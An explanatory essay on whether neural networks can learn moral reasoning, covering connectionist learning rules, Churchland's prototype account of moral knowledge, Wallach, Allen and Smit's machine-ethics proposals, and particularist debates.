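# Can neural networks learn moral reasoning from experience, and how far are they from moral development?

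## What would it mean for a neural network to learn moral reasoning?

An artificial neural network is a computer system of simple connected units whose behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections, called weights. Its builders show it examples instead of writing rules for it to follow, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are correct. Such networks recognise faces, translate languages and write chatbot replies. Since the 1990s, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that this kind of learning also suits morality, because people seem to learn most of what they know about right and wrong from examples, correction and practice, and many never state a general principle.

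In the 2000s, some of the strongest supporters of the idea that neural networks could learn moral reasoning from experience thought the networks of their day were still far from anything a child goes through in growing up. The networks of 2026 are vastly larger. Whether the gap has closed depends partly on what "learning moral reasoning" means, which can range from sorting acts into right and wrong to growing into someone who cares about other people.

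### How a network learns

Connectionism is the view that neural networks can explain and model thinking. An older, rival view is that thinking consists of using rules to manipulate sentence-like symbols, as an ordinary computer program does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* traces connectionism to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed that networks of neuron-like units could carry out logical calculations. Ways to set the connection weights automatically came later.

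One of these, the delta rule, is simple enough to work through by hand. Every unit has an activation, a number that usually lies between 0 and 1. It passes this on multiplied by the weight of the connection, and the receiving unit adds up whatever arrives. During training someone supplies a target, which is the output the unit should have produced. The gap between target and output is the error, and the correction to each weight is:

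change in weight = learning rate × (target − output) × input

The learning rate scales each change to a weight. Suppose a unit has a single input, which is 1 when an act harms someone and 0 when it does not, and an output of 1 means "wrong". The unit is linear, so its output is the input times the weight. The weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. When the trainer presents a harmful act, the output is 0 and the target is 1, so the error is 1 and the weight rises by 0.5 × 1 × 1, to 0.5. For a second harmful act, the output is 0.5 and the error is 0.5, so the weight rises by 0.25, to 0.75. Each harmful act halves the error, and after ten of them the output for a harmful act is above 0.999. Harmless acts don't change the weight, because their input is 0 and the rule multiplies by the input.

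This is learning in the technical sense, but the unit holds only one number, and its output for a dentist's drilling would be "wrong". A second input, for consent, would help. If the training set included surgery and dentistry as well as assaults, the weight on consent would settle at −1 and cancel the effect of the harm input. In practice, trainers use much smaller learning rates and go through all the examples many times, because different cases pull the same weight in different directions.

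A single unit cannot learn some patterns, however long it trains. Suppose two children have done the same chore and a parent hands out treats. The division is unfair if exactly one child gets a treat, and fair if both do or neither does. A unit with one input for each child's treat signals "unfair" when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. With no treats, the sum is zero and must not exceed the threshold, so the threshold cannot be negative. Either treat alone must produce a sum above the threshold, so each weight must be larger than the threshold. But then the two weights together also exceed it, and the unit signals "unfair" when both children get a treat. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", and in 1969 the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks with only an input and an output layer cannot learn it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia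 of Philosophy, their book helped deprive the field of funding for more than a decade.

A hidden layer solves this problem. It is a set of units between input and output where the network forms its own representation of a case. One hidden unit can become active when at least one child gets a treat, and another only when both do. The output unit, which signals unfairness, then gives the first unit a positive weight and the second a negative one. Written as coordinates, the activity of the two hidden units is (0, 0) when neither child gets a treat, (1, 1) when both do, and (1, 0) when only one does, whichever child it is. The two unfair cases therefore have the same representation despite their different inputs. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a rule by which networks can learn such representations. It is usually called backpropagation because it moves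 backwards through the layers, working out how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error and correcting the weights leading into that unit accordingly.

A layer's activation space is the set of all its possible activity patterns. The space has one dimension per unit, so a layer with two hidden units has a square activation space. Similar cases lie close together even in a space with a thousand dimensions. In his 1998 congress paper *Aristotle, Connectionism, and the Morally Excellent Brain*, the philosopher David DeMoss describes a network trained on photographs of faces. Its hidden layer developed one cluster for male faces and another for female faces, each centered on an average, or prototype. The network can handle faces it wasn't trained on because each new photograph lands near one of these clusters. *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues* (Churchland, 1998)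 bases a theory of moral knowledge on the same idea, with acts in place of faces.

### Four things the question can mean

The harm-detecting unit gives verdicts, but few people would say that it reasons. People who ask whether a network can learn moral reasoning may mean whether it can learn to give moral verdicts, give reasons for them, act well or develop morally. Evidence that a network can do one of these is often weak evidence that it can do the others.

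A moral judgement is a verdict that an act, person or state of affairs is right, wrong, good or bad. Any classifier with suitable labels can produce one. Moral competence, the ability to make appropriate judgements based on the considerations that matter, is more demanding. If the wrongful acts in a training set happen to be described with violent-sounding verbs, a network can score well by detecting those verbs. Only testing it on cases where the verb is misleading will then show whether it is morally competent.

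Moral reasoning, strictly speaking, means reaching, defending or revising a judgement by weighing considerations. The small networks that the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained in the 2000s classified cases fairly well but could not give a rationale for any of them. Language models, the large networks behind chatbots, produce long rationales, but it is hard to tell whether a rationale played any part in producing the verdict.

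Being able to reason well about morality doesn't guarantee good conduct. Someone can argue well about honesty and still cheat on their taxes, and a machine that gives good answers in conversation may act differently when it has a task to finish. Much of the early work on moral machines was about conduct. In *Artificial Morality* (2005), Allen, Smit and Wallach set the field the aim of designing artificial agents to act "as if" they were moral agents, which leaves open whether they are. Colin Allen is a philosopher of cognitive science, Wendell Wallach an ethicist then at Yale, and Iva Smit a consultant with a doctorate in psychology. The warning about moral development comes mostly from their papers of that decade and the book that two of them wrote.

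*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes a test that compares a machine's moral conduct with a person's, which Allen had devised earlier with Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. A judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant acts, one by a person and one by a machine, with all clues to identity removed. If the judge identifies the machine more often than chance, the machine fails. Allen, Varner and Zinser recognized that people often behave badly, so being indistinguishable from them may be too low a standard. The test also doesn't show how the machine came to behave as it does.

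Moral development is about how moral abilities are acquired. It is the set of changes through which a child comes to perceive, judge, care about and act on moral matters, and psychologists such as Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg divided parts of it into stages. It can happen without good verdicts, reasons or conduct, and the reverse is also possible. A four-year-old is well into moral development and still gives plenty of bad verdicts. A machine could in principle acquire good verdicts, reasons and conduct in one long training run, without anything that resembles growing up. The lack of development would probably not matter much to someone who only wants a reliable adviser on medical consent. It might matter a great deal if caring about people turns out to be what keeps judgement steady in unfamiliar situations.

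### Three kinds of experience

"Experience" is as loose a word as "learn". The delta rule needs a target, and training methods differ a good deal in what supplies the target or its substitute.

It can come from a person who describes cases and attaches a verdict to each, as in the harm example and Guarini's networks. DeMoss reads Aristotle's account of moral upbringing in a similar way. Adults tell a child "Give Bobby a chance to play" or make her return somebody's ball, often without saying why, and these instructions serve as a training set from which she gradually forms a concept of fairness and the habit of acting on it. The comparison is good up to a point, but a network that learns from labelled cases also learns the labellers' mistakes and blind spots, and it has no independent access to what the labels were about.

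A language model can learn from human text without anyone labelling it, because the model trains by predicting the next word and the text already contains the answer. The text includes advice columns, court judgments, novels, confessions and a great deal of abuse, and a network that predicts it well has to pick up something about how people talk about right and wrong. The model trains on more reports of being lied to or looked after than any human being could read, but has none of these experiences itself. Companies usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, so a present-day chatbot has learned from labels as well as text.

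A system can also learn from the consequences of its own actions. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and a procedure adjusts it according to the rewards that follow, without showing it the correct action in advance. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) describes an environment of this kind, in which an agent explores courses of action and earns rewards for praiseworthy ones. But somebody has to decide which actions are praiseworthy, so the method can become another form of labelling. A child who hits a friend sees the friend cry and perhaps go home, whereas a simulated agent that loses ten points for hitting another agent receives its designer's judgment as a number. To learn from consequences in a fuller sense, the agent would need an environment in which the harm itself affects it.

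People were already complaining about these distinctions when the field was new. In autumn 2005, the American society for artificial intelligence research held a symposium on machine ethics (AAAI, 2005). Bill Hibbard, whose own paper the organisers had turned down, pointed out in his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that every paper about building an ethical machine used logic, except Guarini's, which used a neural network and labelled cases. Nobody had considered reinforcement learning, which Hibbard regarded as the essence of intelligence. He had a grievance, but the symposium's list of contents, which includes "deontological" machines, utilitarian robots and a mechanised logic of duty, broadly supports his description.

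### Top-down and bottom-up

Most of those 2005 papers took what Allen and Wallach call a top-down approach, which means building a moral machine from stated principles such as the golden rule, utilitarianism or the three laws Isaac Asimov wrote for the robots in his stories. With this approach, the designer knows at the outset what counts as right. A bottom-up approach lets the machine acquire its moral responses through learning or evolution, and the goal, as Wallach puts it, is more like an ideal that the process has to discover.

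Top-down designs let people read the principles and argue about them, but the principles are hard for a machine to apply. Asimov based many stories on conflicts among just three laws. *Why Machine Ethics?* adds that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible acts, or none, and that some can't be computed at all, because an act's consequences never end and a machine could never finish adding them up. People can live by principles without calculating every consequence because they rely on a trained sense of which consequences are worth thinking about, which the principles don't include.

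Bottom-up designs also have problems. Evolution and learning are slow, even on a computer that can run through many generations in seconds. The goal of the process is also unclear, since simulated evolution needs a measure of fitness and nobody has a formula for how moral an agent is. And a system that learned its morality from examples may be unable to evaluate whether those examples were good.

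A neural network can be trained bottom-up and still learn a top-down moral theory. For example, a programmer could label ten thousand cases by a utilitarian formula and train a network on them. The network would learn from examples, but its moral content would come from the formula. The comparison with children depends on whether the learner can reach conclusions that its teachers had not already worked out.

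### The assessment by Wallach, Allen and Smit

Wallach, Allen and Smit wanted to combine the top-down and bottom-up approaches in one machine, and had a paper on the two at the 2005 symposium. Wallach and Allen gave the fullest statement of the idea in their book *Moral Machines* (2009), whose eighth chapter is *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up*. General moral theories are hard to apply from the top down, so they turn to Aristotle and the virtues. A virtue such as honesty or generosity is a hybrid because one can describe it explicitly, but a person seems to acquire it only from the bottom up, through practice. Neural networks also learn from the bottom up, so the chapter considers how suitable they are for training robots and software agents to distinguish right from wrong. Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University who has drawn up a design framework for artificial virtuous agents,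 cites five works from 2001 to 2020 that propose virtue ethics as a recipe for moral machines.

The group was cautious throughout about how near such a machine was. Wallach thought that Piaget's and Kohlberg's theories might supply a curriculum for a learning machine, and that engineers would have an advantage over those who teach children because they could educate a single system and then copy it. But he wrote that it was "open to question" whether complex moral faculties could arise from the bottom up at all, and that this would largely depend on "future technological breakthroughs". Moral judgement in many settings, he added, seems to draw on emotions, on having a body among other bodies, on social skill and on a grasp of what others think and feel, and the robotics of 2007 had only rudimentary versions of these.

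Allen and colleagues had raised a different worry the year before. They wrote that "a developmental approach might be the most practicable route to machine ethics," but observed that this route is not very reliable even for human beings. Children with attentive parents and good schools sometimes become cruel adults, so there is little reason to expect better of a machine that imitates the process. Better technology could in principle remove Wallach's doubt, which concerned the technology of the time, but the worry about reliability would apply most strongly to a network that learned exactly as a child does.

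Allen and Wallach later worked with the computer scientist Stan Franklin on *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, which uses LIDA, a general model of human cognition, to combine the bottom-up collection of sensory data with top-down processes for making sense of a situation. They also looked back at *Moral Machines* in a Carnegie Council podcast, where Wallach said the book had highlighted how many capabilities go into moral decisions and how far the computer systems of the day were from having them. He said a machine that made such decisions was "really way out of reach".

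By then the Allen Institute for AI had built Delphi, a language model trained on a large set of moral verdicts, which returned judgements on any situation a visitor typed in. Allen complained that its makers had rejected the top-down approach for a purely bottom-up one without considering a hybrid. He reported that Delphi rated mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, and genocide as acceptable if it saved enough people. Allen takes these failures as evidence that learning from examples needs a check from reflection, but they could also be evidence that this particular network was too small and its training too narrow. Two outputs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

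Allen also described an online drawing game in which a network guesses what the player is sketching. A friend was amazed that its guesses got better as she played. They improved because she had seen which drawings it recognised and had begun to draw like that. The network's weights stayed fixed during play, so it learned nothing. Allen thought this was typical of how people and machines get along, with the people doing all the adapting. A child's moral development is different, because she keeps learning from the people around her.

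The two men disagreed about the long run, though they had smoothed this over in the book. Allen believes that moral machines are possible in principle, but he doesn't expect them soon. Wallach doubts that a computer can have some of the higher capacities that refined moral judgement requires. Allen also admitted that parts of the book had aged badly. It had described the poor state of speech recognition, and Apple put Siri on the iPhone not long afterwards. He mentioned a Google language model and a DALL-E image generator that had come out that week, which places the conversation in April 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT was released.

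## Why did some philosophers think neural networks suited to morality?

Paul Churchland, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, came to morality through the philosophy of science. In the 1980s he began to argue that a scientist's knowledge consists mainly of trained connections in her brain, not sentences stored there. If that was right, it should hold for other kinds of knowledge too, so he tried the idea on mathematics, music and ethics. A 1998 essay applies it to ethics at length. *Neurophilosophy at Work* (Churchland, 2007) reprints that essay alongside a second one on moral rules, and *Rules* (Churchland, 2015) gives a shorter, plainer version of the argument.

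He argued against the idea that morality is at bottom a set of rules. He found this idea on the opening page of the ethics section in a student textbook, and he estimated that at least ninety percent of Western moral philosophers' writing has the same focus. He didn't think brain science could replace moral philosophy. A complete theory of the brain would explain how astronomers come to understand stars, but it wouldn't be a theory of stars. Similarly, it could explain how people acquire moral knowledge without establishing what justice requires.

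### Moral knowledge as a skill

According to Churchland, a morally knowledgeable adult has a large collection of skills. Some are skills of recognition, such as telling that a colleague is embarrassed or that a friend is avoiding a question. Others are skills of action, such as winning trust, apologising well and preventing a quarrel. Her brain stores all of these skills as connection strengths that experience has adjusted, and she may be unable to put much of what she knows into words.

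His model for this is the network that sorted photographs of faces into male and female clusters. It also learned to tell faces from other things and to recognise a handful of people, so its activation space had a large region for faces that contained the male and female clusters. Each cluster contained smaller regions for the people it recognised.

Churchland proposes, by analogy with the face network, that some layer of neurons in the human brain has a moral space with the same structure. Its broadest division separates acts that matter morally from acts that don't. The acts that matter divide into bad and praiseworthy ones, and the bad ones into lying, cheating, betraying, stealing, tormenting, murdering and so on. Each region has a prototype at its centre, and similar vices have prototypes close together. He drew this space with three axes, though a brain would have a great many, and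 labelled the drawing conjectural. He had no brain recordings to support the proposal. Researchers have since looked for comparable structure inside language models.

According to Ward's *Defending Ethical Naturalism* (2005), the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed the idea of a prototype in the 1970s as an alternative to the classical view, on which a concept is defined by a list of properties that every member must have. In the version closest to Churchland's, a thing belongs to a category if its properties, each weighted by importance, add up to a high enough total. Membership comes in degrees. Perjury is an excellent example of a lie, praise for a bad dinner is a poor one, and a true but misleading answer is a borderline case.

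Children acquire moral prototypes from many examples and many mistakes, as the face network did, though Churchland called the artificial training methods of his day a pale reflection of what happens in brains. The order of the examples matters, because a learner often has to master simple distinctions before subtle ones, and so does the choice of examples. Churchland points out that a child who grows up among cruel or treacherous adults may learn very well, but end up with prototypes that more or less work at home and cause trouble everywhere else. As an adult she has to unlearn them, when her brain changes less easily. He says little about what moral capacities an infant might start with.

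For similar reasons, he had no patience with sudden moral conversions. Moral skills take decades to develop, even though someone can adopt a rule or make a resolution in an evening.

### How prototypes produce judgements and arguments

In one of Churchland's examples, an eight-year-old at lunch sees Johnny sneak a banana from the lunch bag next to Michael. She immediately recognizes this as theft, and so understands several things she hasn't observed: the banana is Michael's, he will be upset when he finds out, and there will be a noisy row unless someone steps in. She tells Johnny off. Churchland thinks she doesn't need to deduce anything from a rule about property before doing so.

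Suppose, using invented coordinates, that the relevant layer has only two units, with the prototype for theft at (0.9, 0.2) and the prototype for taking back one's own property at (0.3, 0.8). The sight of Johnny's hand in the bag produces the pattern (0.8, 0.3). This is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14, from the theft prototype and √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, from the other, so the girl perceives a theft. Then a classmate whispers that Michael stole the banana from Johnny ten minutes ago. The scene hasn't changed, but the pattern moves to (0.4, 0.7) and the two distances swap. The girl now sees Johnny taking back his own banana and realises that she has scolded the victim.

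To respond differently to the same sight, a network must be recurrent, with connections running backwards as well as forwards, so that its response depends on its existing state as well as its input. In a feedforward network, activity travels only from input to output, so the same sight always produces the same pattern.

On this account, a case is morally ambiguous when it activates two prototypes that call for incompatible actions. For example, a person may have to decide whether to tell a friend about a petty but hurtful remark someone made about him. Keeping quiet alternately looks kind and dishonest as the person's attention shifts. Two people with the same upbringing can disagree because their different information, hopes and fears activate different prototypes. If they have acquired different prototypes altogether, they may struggle even to understand each other.

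Arguing with someone, then, means trying to shift the activity in their brain from one region to another. Churchland's main example is abortion. Opponents cite an innocent person's right to life, and supporters cite a woman's right to control her own body. He thinks citing these rules settles very little, because the real dispute is over whether an early fetus is a person. So opponents stress its likeness to a defenceless child, while supporters stress its likeness to a clump of cells with no mind.

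This describes a good part of moral argument, though probably not all of it. Both sides of the abortion debate know that an early fetus resembles a clump of cells in some ways and a baby in others. They disagree about which resemblances count, and one possible answer, "only a being with a mind can have a right to life", looks very much like a principle. Some defenders of abortion also argue that it would be permissible even if the fetus were a person. And in the debate Churchland imagines, the opponent of abortion asks why ending the life of a newborn is unacceptable if ending the life of a fetus is acceptable. This question demands consistency, and a network that put the two cases in different regions would classify them without answering it.

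### Three arguments against rules

One of Churchland's three reasons for thinking that rules can't be the basis of morality is that creatures without language also behave morally. A literal rule has to be stated in a language, and he thinks only humans have one. Yet an adult chimpanzee will scold a juvenile that steals food from an infant, and will give the food back to the infant. Wolves comfort wounded companions, and lions share a kill among those that took part in the hunt. After a stroke, his Aunt Betty could no longer produce or understand language, so she couldn't follow a rule that someone stated to her. She still drove, shopped and cooked, comforted tearful children and shared out the pastries fairly.

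The animals are evidence that a social order can exist without stated rules. They are weaker evidence about human morality, which includes promises, contracts and consent, all hard to imagine without language. Aunt Betty's case is more relevant, but she had presumably spent decades hearing and giving moral instruction before her stroke. Her case therefore suggests only that a person can keep using moral skills without language, and leaves open whether she could have acquired them without it. It is also a family memory, and Churchland reports no tests.

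Churchland also pokes fun at a congressman who called the Ten Commandments the foundation of morality but could name only three when a television comedian asked. Churchland presumes that the congressman is still a decent man, and infers that his decency can't come from a list he doesn't remember. However, the three he named included "don't steal" and "don't kill".

The comparison with other kinds of expertise is more persuasive. A concert pianist or a chess grandmaster can't pass on their skill just by explaining it to a novice. A basketball coach can say "pass to whoever has the best chance of scoring", but this doesn't help a player who can't see which teammate that is, and a player who had memorised 10,000 such rules could never find the right one in time. Tact, timing and consolation also seem hard to reduce to rules. The comparison is weaker where people owe each other reasons, because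 explaining a verdict is part of a judge's job, whereas a player can make a brilliant pass without being able to explain it.

Being unable to state a rule also doesn't prove that there isn't one. Most English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", and few could explain why, but a linguist can write down the rule. Boelsen (2015), in *Applied Metascience of Neuroethics*, points out that Churchland's arguments all assume that literal rules require a language. Anyone who thinks that brains can store unspoken rules can accept everything Churchland says about chimpanzees and point guards and still believe that they follow rules.

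Churchland's remaining argument is about time, which he illustrates with chess. An old-fashioned chess program considers each of its legal moves, then each reply, and so on. With about thirty legal moves per turn, looking two moves ahead for both players means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. Looking four moves ahead means 30⁸, about 656 billion, which he rounds up to a trillion. At 100 million evaluations a second, a trillion take nearly three hours. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by being extremely fast, but cyclic processes in the brain reach only about a hundred cycles a second. A human grandmaster therefore can't be playing by exhaustive search, and Churchland doesn't think people handle moral situations that way either.

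He estimates the computer's advantage as trillionfold by multiplying a millionfold lead in clock speed by a millionfold lead in signal speed. This probably counts the same advantage twice, because fast clocks depend partly on fast signals, but a millionfold advantage is enough for his purpose.

A trained network avoids the search because all its connections work at once. Churchland describes a toy network that sorts faces into five emotions. Each of its 4,096 input units connects to all 80 units in a middle layer, which makes 327,680 connections. The brain's version, he says, has four or five layers about ten milliseconds apart, so it can recognise an emotion in less than a few tenths of a second. He also calculates that if every five categories need 327,680 connections, a brain with 100 trillion connections has room for about 1.5 billion categories. He offers this only as an upper limit,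 and it assumes that the toy network's ratio of connections to categories holds for a brain.

The argument from time is strong against the view that people search a huge stock of rules before they act. But chess is slow because players have so many possible consequences to consider, and following a rule like "Don't lie" requires no such search. One does have to notice that the rule applies, and Churchland can fairly reply that this is exactly what his networks are for. Many moral decisions also allow plenty of time, and people take weeks to decide whether to report a colleague or move a parent into a nursing home. When a decision must be quick, people could act from a habit they formed by following a rule during their upbringing.

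Churchland's account still leaves a role for moral principles, which come late and organise what people have already learned. Churchland compares the great moral theories to unifications in physics, such as the discovery that light is an electromagnetic wave. Cases that used to activate many separate prototypes come to activate a single, more general one, as when Thomas Hobbes presents all sorts of obligations as parts of a social contract. Particularists are more sceptical of general principles than Churchland, and deny that moral judgement depends on them at all.

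### Aristotle and practical wisdom

Churchland named Aristotle as the original champion of this view of moral knowledge. DeMoss compares a child's moral upbringing to a training set, finds three abilities in Aristotle's good person, and argues that a network can have each of them. That person's upbringing gives her the habit of acting fairly and a grasp of fairness as an end. She can also see, in a new situation, that a certain act would serve that end. Aristotle calls this insight *nous*, and DeMoss treats it as the mark of practical wisdom.

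Deliberation then has the form of a syllogism. One should be fair; letting Bobby play is a way of being fair; so one should let Bobby play. Learning goes the other way, from many particular acts to the end they all serve. Nobody has to think through these steps consciously. A network does both through the weights that make similar cases produce similar responses.

DeMoss gives the example of a student in a lunch queue who is about to take a ham sandwich but hesitates because she has been reading about animal rights for her ethics course. Her pattern for suffering pigs has moved close to her pattern for suffering people, whom she is already disposed to help, so she leaves the sandwich. She has found a new means to an end she already had. The example illustrates well how a prototype can stretch, but the change began with sentences she read for her course.

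DeMoss also claims that an active pattern is both a recognition of the goal and a disposition to pursue it. The case of EVR, a patient Churchland describes, makes this doubtful. EVR was a respected accountant and devoted father until surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. His IQ was still 140 afterwards, but within six months he had lost his job through irresponsibility and made a series of ruinous financial decisions, and his wife had divorced him. The surgery had cut his practical reasoning off from the bodily and emotional reactions that normally hold people back. Churchland takes the case as evidence that moral failure can be a failure of particular brain structures. But it also suggests that working out what to do and being moved to do it depend on partly separate mechanisms, and a network that could only work out what to do would not be Aristotle's good person.

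Aristotle thought that some ends are the right ones, and DeMoss doesn't try to show which. Casebeer (2001) looks to biology for an answer in *Natural Ethical Facts*, a doctoral dissertation that Churchland supervised and that became a book in 2003. He treats moral claims as claims about what it is for human beings to function properly, much as a biologist says what a heart is for, and he takes the functions partly from recent evolutionary history. In his view, some of these facts settle a moral question and others only narrow the options. They have no bearing on a small number of decisions, where people are free to choose. If living well means functioning properly, then moral knowledge is largely know-how, and he argues that networks are the best available account of know-how.

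Casebeer concludes that biology supports deep friendships, truth-telling, the relief of suffering and liberal democracy. The list is suspect because it includes only things that readers are likely to approve of already. Evolution has presumably also favoured some jealousy and hostility to strangers, and anyone defending a theory of this kind has to explain why those are not proper functions too.

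### What language adds

The philosopher Andy Clark agreed that the kind of know-how networks acquire is a large part of moral thought, but in *Word and Action* (Clark, 2000) he denies that it could be the whole. He argues that all advanced thinking, including moral thinking, depends on an interplay between this basic know-how and the tools of language. In a 1996 chapter, he had already connected moral thought with collaborative problem solving. For example, two neighbours might quarrel over a hedge. One sees an invasion of his garden and the other sees an attack on her privacy, and each may have excellent prototypes. To settle the matter, they have to state their complaints, listen, and find a description of the problem that both can accept. More training on examples would not do this for them, because they have to reach the solution together.

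In his reply, *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition* (2000), Churchland calls Clark's essay "splendid" and admits that an account of brain mechanisms alone would miss "something vital". He accepts Clark's view of language as scaffolding outside the brain. A child who adds a column of figures on paper, writing down the 6 and carrying the 1, moves part of the computation onto the page, where it is easier and more reliable. Moral conversation and argument can help in a similar way. But Churchland insists that this is very different from the traditional philosophical picture, in which a person stores rules in her head and acts on them. On his view, rules are part of the scaffolding, and the brain that uses it still works with prototypes.

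The concession may be larger than it sounds. People who do addition on paper get answers they could never have got in their heads. If moral talk helps in the same way, much of moral reasoning in the strict sense may be possible only with words.

DeMoss describes a similar disagreement between Churchland and the philosopher Daniel Dennett in a footnote. Dennett thought that natural language lets people identify their own concepts, keep them in mind and revise them, and that a creature without language can't do this even if its brain has many useful patterns. Churchland answered that recurrent networks can already produce complex representations that unfold over time, so they don't need a language-like layer. That would explain how one thought follows another, but it doesn't obviously explain how someone stops at a thought and decides that it was mistaken, which is the ability that matters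 most for moral reasoning. Neither philosopher could test his view on a machine that talked, because no network of the time could hold a serious conversation.

### Knowledge or socialisation

A network also learns its trainers' mistakes, and a child in a slave-owning household may likewise learn to see nothing wrong with slavery. Ward quotes Churchland himself raising this problem in 1993, when he asked whether a child who learns to draw moral distinctions is learning "genuine Moral Truths" or undergoing "mere socialization".

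Churchland thought that children learning morality learn how best to run their individual and collective affairs. He judged knowledge by how well someone continues to perform, not by whether sentences in her head match facts outside it. Ward sees this as a form of pragmatism, the American tradition that judges ideas by how well they resolve the difficulties people face. On this view, moral learning is learning to find one's way through a social world, and some ways of doing so are better than others.

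This view can be accused of relativism, since the best way to get along depends on where one lives. Ward replies with a definition from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, who wrote that socialisation is "mere" when people take no critical attitude towards it and have no mechanism for changing it. Ward thinks these mechanisms nearly always exist. Some come from the natural environment. Air pollution in Los Angeles between 1940 and 1960, for example, forced businesses and several levels of government to change, regardless of what people there had grown up believing. Others come from society's competing stories about how to live, because anyone who grows up among several can draw on the others to criticise each one.

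At one point Ward describes good social navigation in network terms, as a setting of the weights that tends to minimise error messages. But those messages have to come from somebody, and in a society that punishes slaves for disobedience and rewards masters for firmness, both groups will receive the fewest error messages by fitting in.

Churchland's own defence appeals to moral progress. The prototypes that a society teaches its children change slowly as people discover what it is like to live with them, and legislatures, courts and bodies of case law preserve more of this experience than anyone could gather in a lifetime. He thinks science works in much the same way. One might object that scientists study a fixed reality, whereas people make morality. Churchland replies that both have a fixed part (the laws of nature for science, basic human nature for morality) and a changeable part (technology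 and institutions).

Two philosophers whose general approach Churchland shared didn't believe in this moral progress. Flanagan thought that moral outlooks mostly drift without direction in response to local conditions. Alasdair MacIntyre thought that modern life had destroyed the close communities in which people used to acquire the virtues. Churchland replied to MacIntyre that physicians, astrologers and alchemists also once shared a coherent Aristotelian science, and hardly anyone wants it back. He thought the Enlightenment had contributed lasting institutions for comparing and criticising ways of life. He replied to Flanagan that moral and scientific learning use the same brain mechanisms and similar institutions, so progress is no less likely in morality than in science.

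The reply to Flanagan is the weaker of these. The same kind of brain that does modern astronomy cast horoscopes for centuries, so the mechanism can't guarantee progress in science or morality. Scientists also have experiments that can show them they are wrong. The harm from a bad social practice often falls on people with no say in it, and those who benefit may never notice an error. Courts and elections help because they let the people who suffer complain and make others respond. But people make these corrections through testimony, argument and law, which returns to Clark's point about language. Correction also requires a learner who can still change. By Flanagan's definition, a network that trains once on other people's verdicts and then stops has only been socialised, however accurate its verdicts are.

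## What did small networks trained on moral cases learn?

Churchland left some role for moral principles, but particularists deny that moral judgement depends on them at all. The best-known particularist, the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, suggested in 1999 that neural networks might show how people can learn right from wrong without principles. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, then spent more than a decade training small networks on moral cases, partly to test Dancy's suggestion.

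### Features that change direction

Particularists usually start from examples, and *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* recounts two of Dancy's. Telling the truth is usually good, but willingly telling a Gestapo agent the truth would be regrettable, even if he only wanted to know the time. Returning what one borrowed is usually good too, but not if the lender turns out to be a thief. Dancy concludes that whether a feature makes an act better or worse always depends on the rest of the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* calls Aristotle a plausible "forefather" of particularism, because he held that moral generalisations are true only for the most part.

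Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, can reply by building in the exceptions, as in "killing is wrong except in self-defence". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists answer that even when such a principle gives the correct verdict, a particular killing is right or wrong because of its own features, not because of the principle.

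"Particularism" refers to two claims, and a person can hold either without the other. The first is that no finite set of exceptionless principles captures morality. The second is that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Simple arithmetic shows why the second claim doesn't establish the first.

Suppose that pleasure adds 1 to an act's moral score and cruelty subtracts 1. Most people think a cruel act is worse if the person enjoys it, so pleasure taken in cruelty should score below −1. Adding the two gives 0, as if enjoying the cruelty excused it. A network without a hidden layer can't get this right with any weights. Pleasure has to raise the score of a harmless act, so its weight must be positive, but it also has to lower the score of a cruel act, so its weight must be negative. The solution is a hidden unit that becomes active only when pleasure and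 cruelty are both present, with a weight of −2 on its connection to the output:

- pleasure alone: 1
- cruelty alone: −1
- pleasure taken in cruelty: 1 − 1 − 2 = −2

Pleasure now raises a harmless act from 0 to 1 and lowers a cruel one from −1 to −2, so whether it counts for or against an act depends on the act's other features, as Dancy claims. But a feature that reverses in this way can still follow a principle. Here, pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in cruelty, which counts against it.

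The sums also fit two descriptions. Pleasure may have switched from good to bad, or it may have still contributed 1 while the combination contributed a further −2. Both descriptions give the same scores, so nobody can choose between them from the verdicts alone. Guarini later tried to settle a similar question by looking at the hidden layer.

### Must there be a pattern?

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) describe someone who changes her moral verdict on an act each time she learns a new plain fact about it. She judges the act wrong when she hears that it broke a promise, changes her mind when she finds out that breaking the promise saved a life, and returns to her first verdict when she learns that many more people died as a result.

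Jackson, Pettit and Smith then argue that any moral concept people can learn must follow some pattern in such facts. Tsu (2012) sets out the steps in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. People are finite, so they learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples, yet they can apply it to new acts. The best explanation is that wrong acts have something in common that learners have come to recognise. If they had nothing in common, the earlier examples would not help people judge new cases.

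What wrong acts have in common may be very complicated. Wittgenstein thought that games share no single property, only overlapping resemblances. One game might share a property F1 with a second, which shares F2 with a third, which shares F3 with a fourth. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all four then have the property "F1 or F2 or F3", and that wrongness could be a much longer list of the same kind. The philosopher Jay Garfield objected that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, and nobody has produced one like that even for games. Tsu agrees that until someone explains how people learn a pattern they can't state, it's reasonable to doubt that they do. Particularists have also appealed to prototype theory, which requires no shared property.

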